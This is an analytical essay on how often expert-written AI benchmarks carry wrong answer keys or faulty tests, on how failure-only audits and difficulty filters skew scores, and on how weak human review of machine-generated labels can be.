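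Early release is reasonable for a benchmark that researchers use to compare models, if its makers save every response, number their versions and set aside expert hours for repairs. It is much harder to defend for a test used to decide whether a model is safe to release, because that decision is made before the test's errors are corrected. Such a test would be better with fewer items, all fully reviewed. In seven weeks, the four experts in the illustration could give about 60 items two independent hours of review each and settle the disputes.

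## How many labels are wrong in benchmarks that experts wrote or checked?

By contrast, Humanity's Last Exam has thousands of questions, and each got a few minutes of review. Neither review round required reviewers to work out the answer. In the first, Phan and colleagues gave reviewers up to five minutes per question and asked them to check that the answer "makes sense as a possible response". In the second, reviewers scored each question from 0 to 6, using score descriptions that cover scope, originality, difficulty and interest but not whether the answer is right.

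The organisers also offered contributors $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for any accepted question. To qualify, a question had to pass the difficulty filter, and a wrong answer key makes a question more likely to pass.

Before release, Phan and colleagues had experts audit a sample of 300 questions. The organisers then removed or rewrote questions with similar faults to those found, such as open-ended wording or reliance on rounded numbers, and audited a fresh sample of 300. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%, which would be about 385 of the 2,500 questions. If that estimate rests on the second sample alone, its margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way.

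In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published a much higher error rate for two subjects in an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Phan and colleagues responded with the targeted review, which gave 18%, or 25% if a single objection was enough to count against a question. They consider the single-objection rule close to FutureHouse's method. A good part of the gap between 18% and 30% may therefore come from how the two teams counted objections rather than from differences in their experts' judgements.

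### What HLE-Verified changed

*HLE-Verified* re-examined all 2,500 questions in HLE. Researchers at Alibaba, who later tested the company's own Qwen models among others, kept 668 questions as they were, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The unchanged questions make up 27% of HLE, but this understates the share that was sound, because the repaired group includes questions where only the rationale was faulty, which doesn't affect scores, and others where the fault was in the notation. In computer science, notation and formatting made up 95% of the defects in problem statements.

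The change in scores gives a better idea of how many questions had a fault that mattered. The Alibaba team reports that accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on the text-only questions, and by 30 to 40 points on those whose problem or answer it had changed. Scores on the unchanged questions should stay about the same, so the changed ones must account for nearly the whole gain. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, so the changed questions make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation for the other six models in the results table gives 24% to 29%. The ranking of the seven models did not change.

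Most faulty answers were wrong rather than vague or incomplete, including 97% of those in biology and medicine. Some of the corrections are still debatable. One example is a question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second model would accept the drafts if both models were identical. The original answer was "less than always", because different hardware operations round numbers slightly differently. The corrected answer is "always", which is mathematically right for the algorithm, but an engineer who had seen it run on real hardware might defend the original.

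### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

HLE could have this many wrong keys even if its contributors were careful, because its filter keeps only items that models fail. Suppose contributors draft 1,000 items, and 50 of them, or 5%, have wrong keys. If models fail 95% of those 50 and 20% of the 950 sound items, then 47.5 items with wrong keys and 190 sound items pass the filter. Wrong keys now make up 20% of the 237.5 remaining items, four times the rate among the drafts.

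In general, if *e* is the share of drafts with wrong keys, *w* the rate at which models fail those items, and *s* the rate at which they fail sound items, then:

share of surviving items with wrong keys = *e* × *w* / (*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *s*)

As models improve, they fail fewer of the sound items, so *s* falls. If models failed only 5% of the sound items, 47.5 sound items and 47.5 bad ones would remain, and half of the benchmark's items would be bad. An evaluator who wants harder questions each year therefore needs better checking each year to keep the error rate from rising.

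HLE's filter was about as selective as the one in the example, letting through under 19% of attempts compared with 24%. But nobody has measured how many of the drafts had wrong answer keys, so we can't calculate how much of HLE's error rate the filter caused.

If the filter did select for wrong answer keys, the affected questions should be easier than the rest once corrected, because they didn't have to be hard to pass it. The results in HLE-Verified fit this prediction. All seven models scored higher on the changed questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole; Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the changed questions and 29% overall. But the repair process could also explain this result, because it drew on answers from several models, and experts who rely on those answers will tend to write keys that models agree with.

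### Six physics benchmarks

Physicists who use leading models in their work often report good results, yet the same models score badly on physics benchmarks. To find out why, Ansari, Sun and colleagues audited six benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026). The team consisted of faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale University. Three of the benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, consist of exercises and exam-style problems. The other three, HLE-Physics (the physics part of HLE), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt, contain original questions written by experts.

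The auditors sorted the errors into three types. A *benchmark error* is a defect in the materials, such as a wrong reference answer or a missing assumption. In a *grader error*, the materials are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejects it. In a *model error*, the materials are sound and the model is wrong.

One HLE question about the apparent positions of four stars asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The reference answer was −√2, but the correct answer is 2 − √2. The contributor derived the right expression and then made a mistake in the final arithmetic. A reviewer could have rejected the reference answer in seconds, without knowing physics or solving the problem, because a cosine is never greater than 1 and so the fraction can't be negative.

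The fault in CritPt question 44 is harder to spot. Solvers must give the energy of a magnetic model to three decimal places, but the question doesn't write out the formula for it. Physicists use two conventions for the quantities in that formula, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A specialist would notice the omission, but a reviewer from another field would probably assume there was one standard convention.

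Of the 308 errors that Ansari and colleagues report, 194 were in the materials, 95 in the grading and 19 in the model's work:

| Benchmark | Questions | Reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 failures | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 failures | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 failures | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 failures | 18 | 3 | 1 |
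| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56, passed or failed | 21 | unknown | 5 |

The total combines two kinds of audit. For HLE-Physics, PHYBench, UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, the team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. The 308 errors are therefore not a representative sample, and the 63% of them that lay in the materials is not the share of physics questions that are faulty. That share is 60% for CMT-Benchmark and 38% for the 56 audited CritPt questions. It is at least 43% for HLE-Physics, where the team found 86 faulty questions out of 202 but did not check the ones the model passed. The corresponding minimums are 13% for PHYBench, 18% for UGPhysics and 26% for PRISM-Physics.

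### Where the higher physics scores came from

After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the first figure is for 202 questions and the second for 116, because the team excluded the 86 with benchmark errors. Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives the number of answers that the grader accepted on an average attempt:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before and after | Accepted answers before and after |
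|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% | 95.5, 91.3 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% | 83.0, 75.5 |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% | 26.5, 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% | 13.0, 70.0 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% | 30.5, 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% | 22.6, 47.3 |

On HLE-Physics, the model had about four fewer accepted answers after the audit than before, so its score rose mostly because questions were removed. Deleting any 86 of the 98 questions the model got wrong, sound or not, would have raised the score by about as much. The audit was right to exclude the questions it did if the physicists judged them correctly, but the higher score is not evidence that they did.

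The 116 remaining questions also favor GPT-5.6-Sol, which had already passed 104 of them in the run used to select cases for the audit. A question with a bad key stayed in if GPT-5.6-Sol happened to match the key, even if Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a point for a correct answer. Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.6-Sol by 0.3 points before the audit and by 3 points after it. The change is small, but it is in the direction one would expect when questions are selected for audit based on GPT-5.6-Sol's failures.

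PHYBench and PRISM-Physics are different because the number of accepted answers did rise. Both used rule-based graders that could reject a correct answer for its form. On PHYBench, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader awarded nothing. On PRISM-Physics, a reviewer wrote of one rejected answer, "The two responses are identical." The team regraded with a language model, which recognises equivalent expressions much better but is also more lenient, so it may accept a few wrong answers.

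For CritPt, most of the gap also seems to come from the grading. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had reported the original 32.3% on all 70 questions. CritPt's official answers are secret, and its public evaluation service returns only a total, so the Yale reviewers solved the questions themselves. Graded against their answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions with the original wording. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two raised this to 87.5%, so these changes account for only about 5 of the 55 points. The 14 unaudited questions can't account for the rest either, because the model would still have scored 66% on the full set if it had failed all of them.

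Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the remaining factor, the difference between the two evaluations, and compare it to the grading failures on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. This is plausible, but while the official key is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the grader is too strict or the official answers are wrong. The reviewers' own key could also contain errors. A single reviewer handled each problem and could use AI tools, and if a tool and the tested model made the same mistake, the model got credit for it. The higher score has some independent support. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements and measured 88.4% for its own model, Fable 5.1. The questions and the model differ, but the similar result makes a serious mistake at Yale less likely.

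### What an audit of failures misses

Auditors start with the questions a model fails because this leaves fewer to review. On HLE-Physics, it cut the number from 202 to 98. But this method finds only the label errors that lower the model's score. Suppose the answer key to a 200-question test has 20 errors. On 15 of these questions, the model answers correctly and loses a point. On the other five, it gives the same wrong answer as the key and gains a point. An audit of failures can find the 15 errors but not the other five. Correcting only those 15 would raise the score by 7.5 percentage points, while correcting all 20 would raise it by 5.

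Auditors' mistakes also push the score up. An auditor who wrongly blames the key for a model's failure raises the score, whether by changing the key or deleting the item, while one who wrongly blames the model leaves the score unchanged. The audit cannot lower the score because nobody reviews the items the model passed.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or at least 16% of the full benchmark. The other 362 problems probably include few tests that reject all correct solutions, because o3 consistently passed them, but they may include tests that accept incorrect ones.

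Over a third of the 138 problems had tests that required details of one particular solution. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out, as in the SymPy problem with three faults.

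GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release history. An audit of only GPT-5.2's failures would have skipped these 31 tasks, even though a pass that depends on memory is also misleading.

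OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for tests that were too lenient as well as too strict. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two groups reviewed the flagged tasks separately. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

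The engineers found tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, while the agent review found them in 4.1%. Labels like these make a model look better than it is. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so there may be more.

### When experts check every problem

In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) avoided selection bias by reviewing all 65 test problems in SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming, whether or not models had passed them. Each problem is split into steps, and most of the tests compare the program's output with a stored number. A model gets credit for a whole problem only if every step passes.

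The reviewers found 263 defects. They dropped one problem because no method could reproduce its answer. The remaining 64 problems had 192 defects that cause the tests to reject correct solutions, and these affected 155 of the 287 steps and 58 of the 64 problems. Only eight defects made a test too lenient, a much smaller share than in SWE-bench Pro, perhaps because a test that compares answers to a stored number is more likely to be too strict than too lenient.

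The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was a question that did not specify which convention to use, although the answer key followed only one. In one problem, a standard matrix algorithm can stop before or after its last operation, which flips some signs but does not change the final product. Both versions are valid, but only one matched the key. After the corrections, the share of whole problems that GPT-5.6 Sol solved rose from 23.4% to 92.2%. Both figures cover the same 64 problems, so the rise does not come from removing questions.

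A model can sometimes pass a defective test. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 58% of the original steps, although only 46% of them were free of defects that reject correct solutions, so it must have passed some defective steps, probably by guessing the unstated convention. If an audit reports only the number of defects, readers therefore can't work out how far off the scores are.

Corrections can also change which model looks best. On whole problems, Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth. It had originally led by a single problem, and most scores come from one run, so the reversal mainly shows how little the original ranking meant. Hu and colleagues had a second expert check every change, but some of the gain still depends on judgements about whether an added detail supplies a missing convention or gives a helpful hint.

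FrontierMath did no better than most of these benchmarks, since Epoch AI's June 2026 correction fixed errors in 42% of its problems.

These error rates may not be typical, because researchers tend to audit a benchmark when something already looks wrong. Hu and colleagues investigated after scores had stopped rising, OpenAI after progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the Yale team after seeing results that didn't match physicists' experience. A random sample of expert benchmarks might show lower error rates, though it would also include many with mistakes that have gone unnoticed because the benchmarks are rarely used.

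### How often are the auditors wrong?

In the Yale audit, two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 failures from the first four benchmarks and chose the same type of error 71% of the time. If their choices were spread over the three types in the same proportions as the final verdicts, chance would give 47% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.46. The reviewers, who were physics doctoral students, might have agreed less if they had worked independently, but they both saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case.

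In 34 of the 56 disagreements, both reviewers cleared the model, but one blamed the materials and the other blamed the grader. Reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases, or 11% of the failures reviewed twice. A third reviewer settled every dispute. The final count has 12 model errors among the 250 failures, so the third reviewer must have cleared the model in at least 10 of the 22 cases.

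The auditors may have got some of those verdicts wrong, and a few mistakes would noticeably change the HLE-Physics score. If 10% of the 86 excluded questions were sound and GPT-5.6-Sol had got them wrong, its corrected score would be about 73% instead of 78.7%. If a quarter were sound, it would be about 66%. Both figures are well above the original 47.3%, so the finding that the benchmark understated the model's ability holds even if the auditors made a fair number of mistakes. The claim that models have nearly mastered this kind of question depends much more on the auditors being right.

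The Yale reviewers also had no label for a question they couldn't decide. They could skip up to 15 questions outside their expertise, but otherwise had to blame the materials, the grader or the model. The Alibaba team allowed "uncertain". Of the physics questions it didn't keep unchanged, it found fewer than 30% of the answers valid and left most of the rest undecided. The two teams looked at many of the same questions, and their verdicts may differ in confidence partly because their forms offered different options.

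The two teams also defined errors differently. The Alibaba team accepted an unstated assumption if it was standard in the field. Ansari and colleagues counted a missing assumption as an error if the reader needed it and couldn't infer it unambiguously from the problem. A strict reader can find something missing in almost any physics question, so error rates from two audits are comparable only if both used the same rule.

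### How much of the error comes from haste?

It is unclear how many of HLE's wrong keys resulted from its five-minute review limit, because its organisers never gave comparable questions a longer review. More time would surely have caught some of the errors, though reviewers should have caught the negative answer to the question about stars even in five minutes. HLE also had a difficulty filter, prizes for defeating models and questions on very obscure subjects, any of which could produce bad keys.

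SWE-bench Verified suggests that haste doesn't explain every error, since many faulty tests got past three independent reviewers. A reviewer who reads a task description and its tests can easily find both reasonable. The mismatch shows up when a correct fix written in a different way fails the tests. OpenAI could observe such failures across 64 attempts by a model that the original reviewers didn't have.

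By a rough division, 42 of the 192 defects in SciCode that caused correct solutions to be rejected were surface faults, such as garbled text or a misplaced bracket, which a proofreader with no training in the field could have found. Finding the other 150, or 78%, required knowledge of the physics or mathematics. More time would have helped with those only if the reviewer was the right specialist, and even a specialist would often have had to redo the calculation.

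An organiser could test whether reviewers miss wrong answer keys because of haste or lack of knowledge. The organiser would take items with proven answers, put wrong keys on some of them, and randomly assign specialists to spend either five minutes or two hours on each item. The difference in how many wrong keys the two groups caught would measure the effect of time. Repeating the test with experts from neighbouring fields would show whether two hours can make up for not being a specialist.

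## What does "human-verified" mean when a machine wrote the label?

Most of the faulty answers in those benchmarks came from people. Many projects now have a language model write the labels and ask a person to check them, because reading an answer usually takes less time than working one out. The project may then call its labels "human-verified", a term that arguably covers anything from an expert solving every item and comparing the results to someone skimming a spreadsheet and clicking "approve".

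In *assisted review*, the reviewer sees the machine's label and can accept or change it. *Nominal sign-off* is human approval with too little checking to catch most errors. The finished labels can look the same, so a reader has to rely on records of the checking to tell which one took place.

### Five degrees of checking

| Degree, from strongest to weakest | What the reviewer does | Record it leaves |
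|---|---|---|
| Independent labels, compared afterwards | Labels the item before seeing the machine's label | Two sets of labels and a list of disagreements |
| Assisted review with a written reason | Sees the machine's label and explains why it is right or wrong | Reasons that a later expert can check |
| Assisted review in which accepting is the default | Sees the machine's label and acts only to change it | The changes, and perhaps the time spent |
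| Spot check | Checks a sample of the labels | An error rate for the sample |
| Approval without inspection | Signs off the whole set | A name and a date |

Independent labels are the best evidence of human review because the reviewer has to choose an answer before seeing the machine's label. A written reason is weaker evidence, though a good one mentions something that only a person who had read the item would know. Written reasons were stronger evidence before reviewers could ask a chatbot to write them.

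When labels are accepted by default, a reviewer's changes are the only record of the review. If a reviewer changes 20 out of 1,000 labels, the other 980 may include some they studied for ten minutes and some they never opened.

The ranking mixes how carefully reviewers check labels with what share of the labels they check. Experts who independently label a random 200 of 10,000 items give a better estimate of the set's error rate than a reviewer who glances at all 10,000, but they can correct errors only in those 200.

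### Human labels set beside machine labels

*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) studies whether a model's internal states reveal early on that its reasoning will succeed. This required labels marking the model's answers to mathematics problems as right or wrong. GPT-4o mini labelled the training data, and master's students in science and engineering labelled the test data, using the question and a reference answer. The students agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91% to 95% of answers, depending on the problem set. It was sensible to have them label the test data, because errors there directly distort the reported result. For a second model, however, GPT-4o mini labelled everything, including the test data, and the study advises caution about those results.

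A careful comparison may also fail to show which labels are right. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used a language model to label distorted patterns of thinking, such as always expecting the worst. Three experts then examined 101 items on which the model disagreed with the reference labels. They saw both labels in random order and didn't know which was the model's, so they couldn't defer to it. Their choices split almost evenly between the two sets. They also disagreed with one another (the kappas for the three pairs of experts were 0.44, 0.16 and 0.11), and the study concluded that the check neither proved nor disproved the validity of either set. An honest description of such labels would add that expert review didn't establish which were right.

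### Reviewers who start from the machine's version

*RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) required reviewers to comment in writing on every problem they reviewed. Its training set contains 14,056 research-level mathematics problems, which AI agents extracted from papers and problem lists and rewrote so that each could stand alone. Four doctoral students in mathematics each received about 1,000 problems and chose those they felt familiar enough to review, at $26 per review. For each one, the student rated five aspects of the problem statement, wrote an opinion, and filled in an error note, even if only to state that there was no error. These written requirements make it harder to approve a problem carelessly.

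The 138 reviews cover at most 1% of the problems. Five reviews report a specific defect that could mislead or block a specialist. If the sample were random, that would suggest about 500 such problems in the full set. But the students picked problems they understood, so they may have skipped some of the worst, since a missing definition makes a problem harder to understand. Their fields were number theory, algebraic geometry, topology and dynamics, which leaves out mathematical physics and discrete mathematics, 28% of the set.

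Son and colleagues reasonably avoided making the students guess about unfamiliar subjects, but they could have done this by drawing problems at random within each student's field. They had GPT-5.5 check a random sample of 500 problems, and it judged 94.2% of them self-contained, but the sample the experts judged was hand-picked. The experts' five ratings also cover only the wording of the problems, not the agents' labels of each problem as open, partially solved, solved or unknown.

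ContentBench tests how well cheap models sort short posts about academic research into five categories, such as genuine praise and sarcastic critique. Haman (2026) reports in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each post separately, and it stayed in the set only if all three agreed. Haman himself reviewed all 1,000 final posts and labels, accepting the models' label by default and looking for obvious mismatches.

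He acknowledges that this check is not a substitute for measuring agreement between human coders. When describing the check, he does not say how many labels he changed or how long he took. The posts are about 80 words long, so just reading them at 240 words a minute would take over five hours.

Requiring three models to agree helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each mislabelled a random 5% of posts, all three would be wrong together on about one post in 8,000. If all three mislabelled the same posts, they could agree on a wrong label for up to 5%. For half of the set, the agreed label also had to match the category that the writing model had been asked for, which would remove some of those errors. Haman had to catch the rest by reading the posts, and he could probably do so. Most academics would recognise the sarcasm, for example, in a post that admires a result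 that holds "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Still, a colleague could have labelled 100 posts in an hour or two without seeing the models' labels, which would have given readers an estimate of how often a person disagrees with the key.

*ImagenWorld* (2026), an evaluation of image generators, used a different form of assisted review. Software listed possible faults in each picture, and 22 annotators ticked the ones they agreed with. This is better than requiring annotators to act only when they reject a fault. But to report a fault the software had missed, they had to switch to a manual mode and type a description or draw a box, so missed faults were probably the most likely to go unreported. Each annotation took 30 to 90 seconds. *ImagenWorld* calls the annotators experts, although they were mainly graduate students fluent in English. That background is probably enough to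 spot a hand with six fingers, but readers who see only the word "expert" might assume more specialized qualifications.

### What it costs to hide the labels

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) tried both showing annotators the machine's labels and hiding them. The researchers had the model DeepSeek-V3 label 10,000 Polish texts for 24 qualities, such as joyful, ironic or trustworthy, to train smaller models. Two annotators first reviewed 40 texts with DeepSeek's labels in view, and their agreement with the model and with each other ranged from 70% to 80%. In a second round, they assigned the labels without seeing DeepSeek's. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The annotators then reviewed another 160 texts with the labels visible again.

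The annotators often disagreed with the model, so they didn't accept every label they saw. But the comparison is too small to rule out that the visible labels influenced them. If the second round used the same 40 texts, the annotators may have remembered DeepSeek's labels from the first. A much larger experiment, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), found that annotators shift towards suggested labels.

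This makes the final agreement figures hard to interpret. The annotators scored 0.79 with each other, and 0.82 and 0.80 with DeepSeek, on a measure that counts agreement about which qualities are present. DeepSeek's labels may be close to those a typical reader would give, or both annotators may have leaned towards them. Hiding the labels would have ruled out the second explanation. It would have taken 50% more time on 160 short texts, which seems reasonable when the annotators' job was to find out how reliable the model was.

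The process diagram in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* shows human annotators verifying the labels before the smaller models are trained on them, but those annotators saw only 200 texts, or 2% of the set.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large chunks of the work under close human direction.

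According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how much AI had contributed to them, and a separate Claude judge set the levels, which are the labels here. IT之家 describes no human check of the ratings. If there was none, they have even less claim to be called human-verified than labels a person approved without inspecting, although Anthropic could fairly reply that it disclosed Claude's role.

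The judge rated more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above and 26% at level 4, so it rated at least 64% at level 3. The 26% figure therefore depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between levels 3 and 4. If it wrongly promoted a tenth of the work that belonged at level 3, the true figure for level 4 would be about 19%. Generous rating can't easily explain the rise since February if the judge rated both months the same way.

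Comparisons between companies would be less reliable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026), Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar numbers, partly so that people can compare laboratories. If each laboratory's own model sets the levels, a difference between two laboratories may come from how their models rate the work. Anthropic could test Claude's ratings fairly easily, because the people who know how much Claude did are on its staff. It could pick 200 tasks at random and have the researchers who supervised them rate them without seeing Claude's ratings.

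### Annotators who use a model without saying so

Some labels that a project buys as human also come from a machine. If an annotator pastes each item into a chatbot and submits its answer, the project will record the answers as independent human labels, even though a person may not have judged any of the items.

In the best-known estimate, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) concluded that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the Prolific platform admitted using a model for open-ended questions. It also reports a survey of researchers, run between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 respondents who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model use. Among those with over five years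 of experience, 60% had noticed it, so some of the others had probably missed it. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

All these figures concern written answers. Model use may be even harder to notice when annotators only choose a category. The 44 researchers most often mentioned two signs of it, an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Choosing one of five categories produces no writing to examine, and annotators can hide their speed by waiting a minute before clicking.

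Agreement statistics may not reveal a model among the annotators either. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and measured how much the group's agreement changed. The change was small enough for the model to pass as a member of the group in a set of film ratings, but they couldn't establish this for a set from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

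There seems to be no comparable estimate for expert contractors. Mercor says it has caught some of its contractors doing this, but that doesn't give a rate. Experts may have more to lose than crowd workers if a client catches them. But a chatbot saves them more time on a hard item, and many now use one in their ordinary work and may not think of it as cheating.

A project that needs independent labels should tell annotators not to consult a model, although Velutharambath and colleagues warn that such instructions can give people the idea of using one. It could also ask annotators afterwards whether they used a model and promise that their answer won't affect their pay. Nine of the 44 researchers had learned of model use because workers told them without being asked.

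### What a reader needs to know

To judge a claim that people verified a set of labels, a reader needs five facts:

- who the reviewers were, and whether they were trained in the subfield of the items they checked
- what they saw first, the item alone or the item with a machine's label
- how many minutes they spent on each item
- what share of the labels they changed
- what share of the items they covered, and how the project chose those items

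Haman reports the first two and the last for ContentBench. Son and colleagues also report how many reviews found a defect. They state the pay per review, which at least shows that they expected reviewers to do more than glance at the material.

Many papers leave out even more basic details. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 computational linguistics conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and checked each for 20 details about its human evaluation of long texts written by models. Most papers gave the sample size and something about the annotators. Only about half included the annotators' guidelines or justified the choice of qualities to judge, and very few reported statistical confidence. These counts are generous, since a paper got credit for giving any information on a point. The survey covers people who judge a model's writing, so it is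 only indirect evidence about how projects report assisted review. Nobody seems to have counted how often papers state the share of machine labels that reviewers changed.

A useful disclosure can be very short. Mei and colleagues used three language models to decide which papers on long texts involved human evaluation, and the models rejected 1,729 papers as lacking it. The researchers then read a random 50 of the rejected papers and found three that did involve it. From these figures, a reader can estimate that the models wrongly rejected about 100 papers, but can't tell which ones.

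### Why a low change rate is ambiguous

Suppose reviewers go through 1,000 machine labels and change 20 of them. The project might present the 2% change rate as proof that the machine is accurate. But the number of changes depends on how many labels were wrong and also on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong labels that reviewers detect and correct. If reviewers never change a correct label, then:

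change rate = share of labels wrong at the start × catch rate

Very different situations therefore produce the same 20 changes. The last column gives the *residual label error*, the share of labels still wrong after review.

| Wrong at the start | Catch rate | Labels changed | Still wrong | Residual label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 | 18% |

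A high change rate shows that the reviewers did not approve every label, but some of their changes may have replaced correct labels with wrong ones. When experts agree as poorly as those who judged the cognitive distortions, another reviewer might well have changed different labels.

A 2% change rate is somewhat more reassuring if reviewers spent 20 minutes on each item than if they spent ten seconds, although a slow reviewer from the wrong field may also miss most errors. To tell whether few labels were wrong or reviewers missed the errors, the project has to measure either the share of errors reviewers catch, for instance by planting known errors, or the number of labels that were wrong at the start.

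To estimate how many machine labels were wrong before review, an expert can label a random sample without seeing the machine's labels. Suppose reviewers changed 20 of 1,000 machine labels, and the expert's sample shows that 15 of 100 were wrong before review. That suggests about 150 of the 1,000 were wrong to begin with, so at least 130 would still be wrong. With a sample of 100, the starting number could plausibly be as low as 80, but even then the reviewers would have missed at least 60.

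## Do reviewers correct machine labels or accept them?

Even a diligent reviewer can let 60 of 80 wrong labels through, because people judge a question differently once they have seen an answer to it. Psychologists describe two reasons. *Anchoring* is the tendency to keep a judgment close to the first value seen. A chemist who reads "4.2 grams" in an answer key, roughly estimates 5 and decides that 4.2 is close enough may be anchoring on the key. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. A chemist with this bias carefully calculates 5.1, sees that the software got 4.2, and assumes their own calculation is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to research on aviation. A colleague's draft can anchor a reviewer as easily as a machine's, but automation bias depends on how much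 the reviewer trusts the machine.

Fatigue should strengthen both, because redoing a calculation takes effort and accepting an answer takes almost none. The registration of a trial with physicians, reproduced by MedPath, lists tiredness, time pressure and financial incentives for speed among the factors that worsen automation bias. This is the investigators' reasoning, not a finding. Paying reviewers per item creates such an incentive. At $4 per item, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each item earns $24 an hour, while one who accepts each label after 30 seconds earns $480. A pre-filled form makes accepting easier still, because leaving the answer alone counts as agreement, whereas a blank form requires even a careless reviewer to choose an answer.

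People also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for expert benchmarks because their items are often hard to check.

### The same quotes with and without suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT measured how much machine suggestions change people's labels. They report 410 crowd workers and over 7,000 annotations in the preprint, but 350 workers in the abstract of the published version. The main dataset has 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. For each quote, workers ticked every label that applied from a list of 20, which included "Employers" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

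One group worked without suggestions. The other three groups saw GPT-4's labels as a line of "suggested tags", as the same line with AI named as the source, or as highlights already on the form. Each worker was in only one group. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose, depending on how many of the five workers had to agree.

| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
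|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the group with pre-highlighted labels. GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, and a doubling across 200 quotes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and found a similar but somewhat weaker effect.

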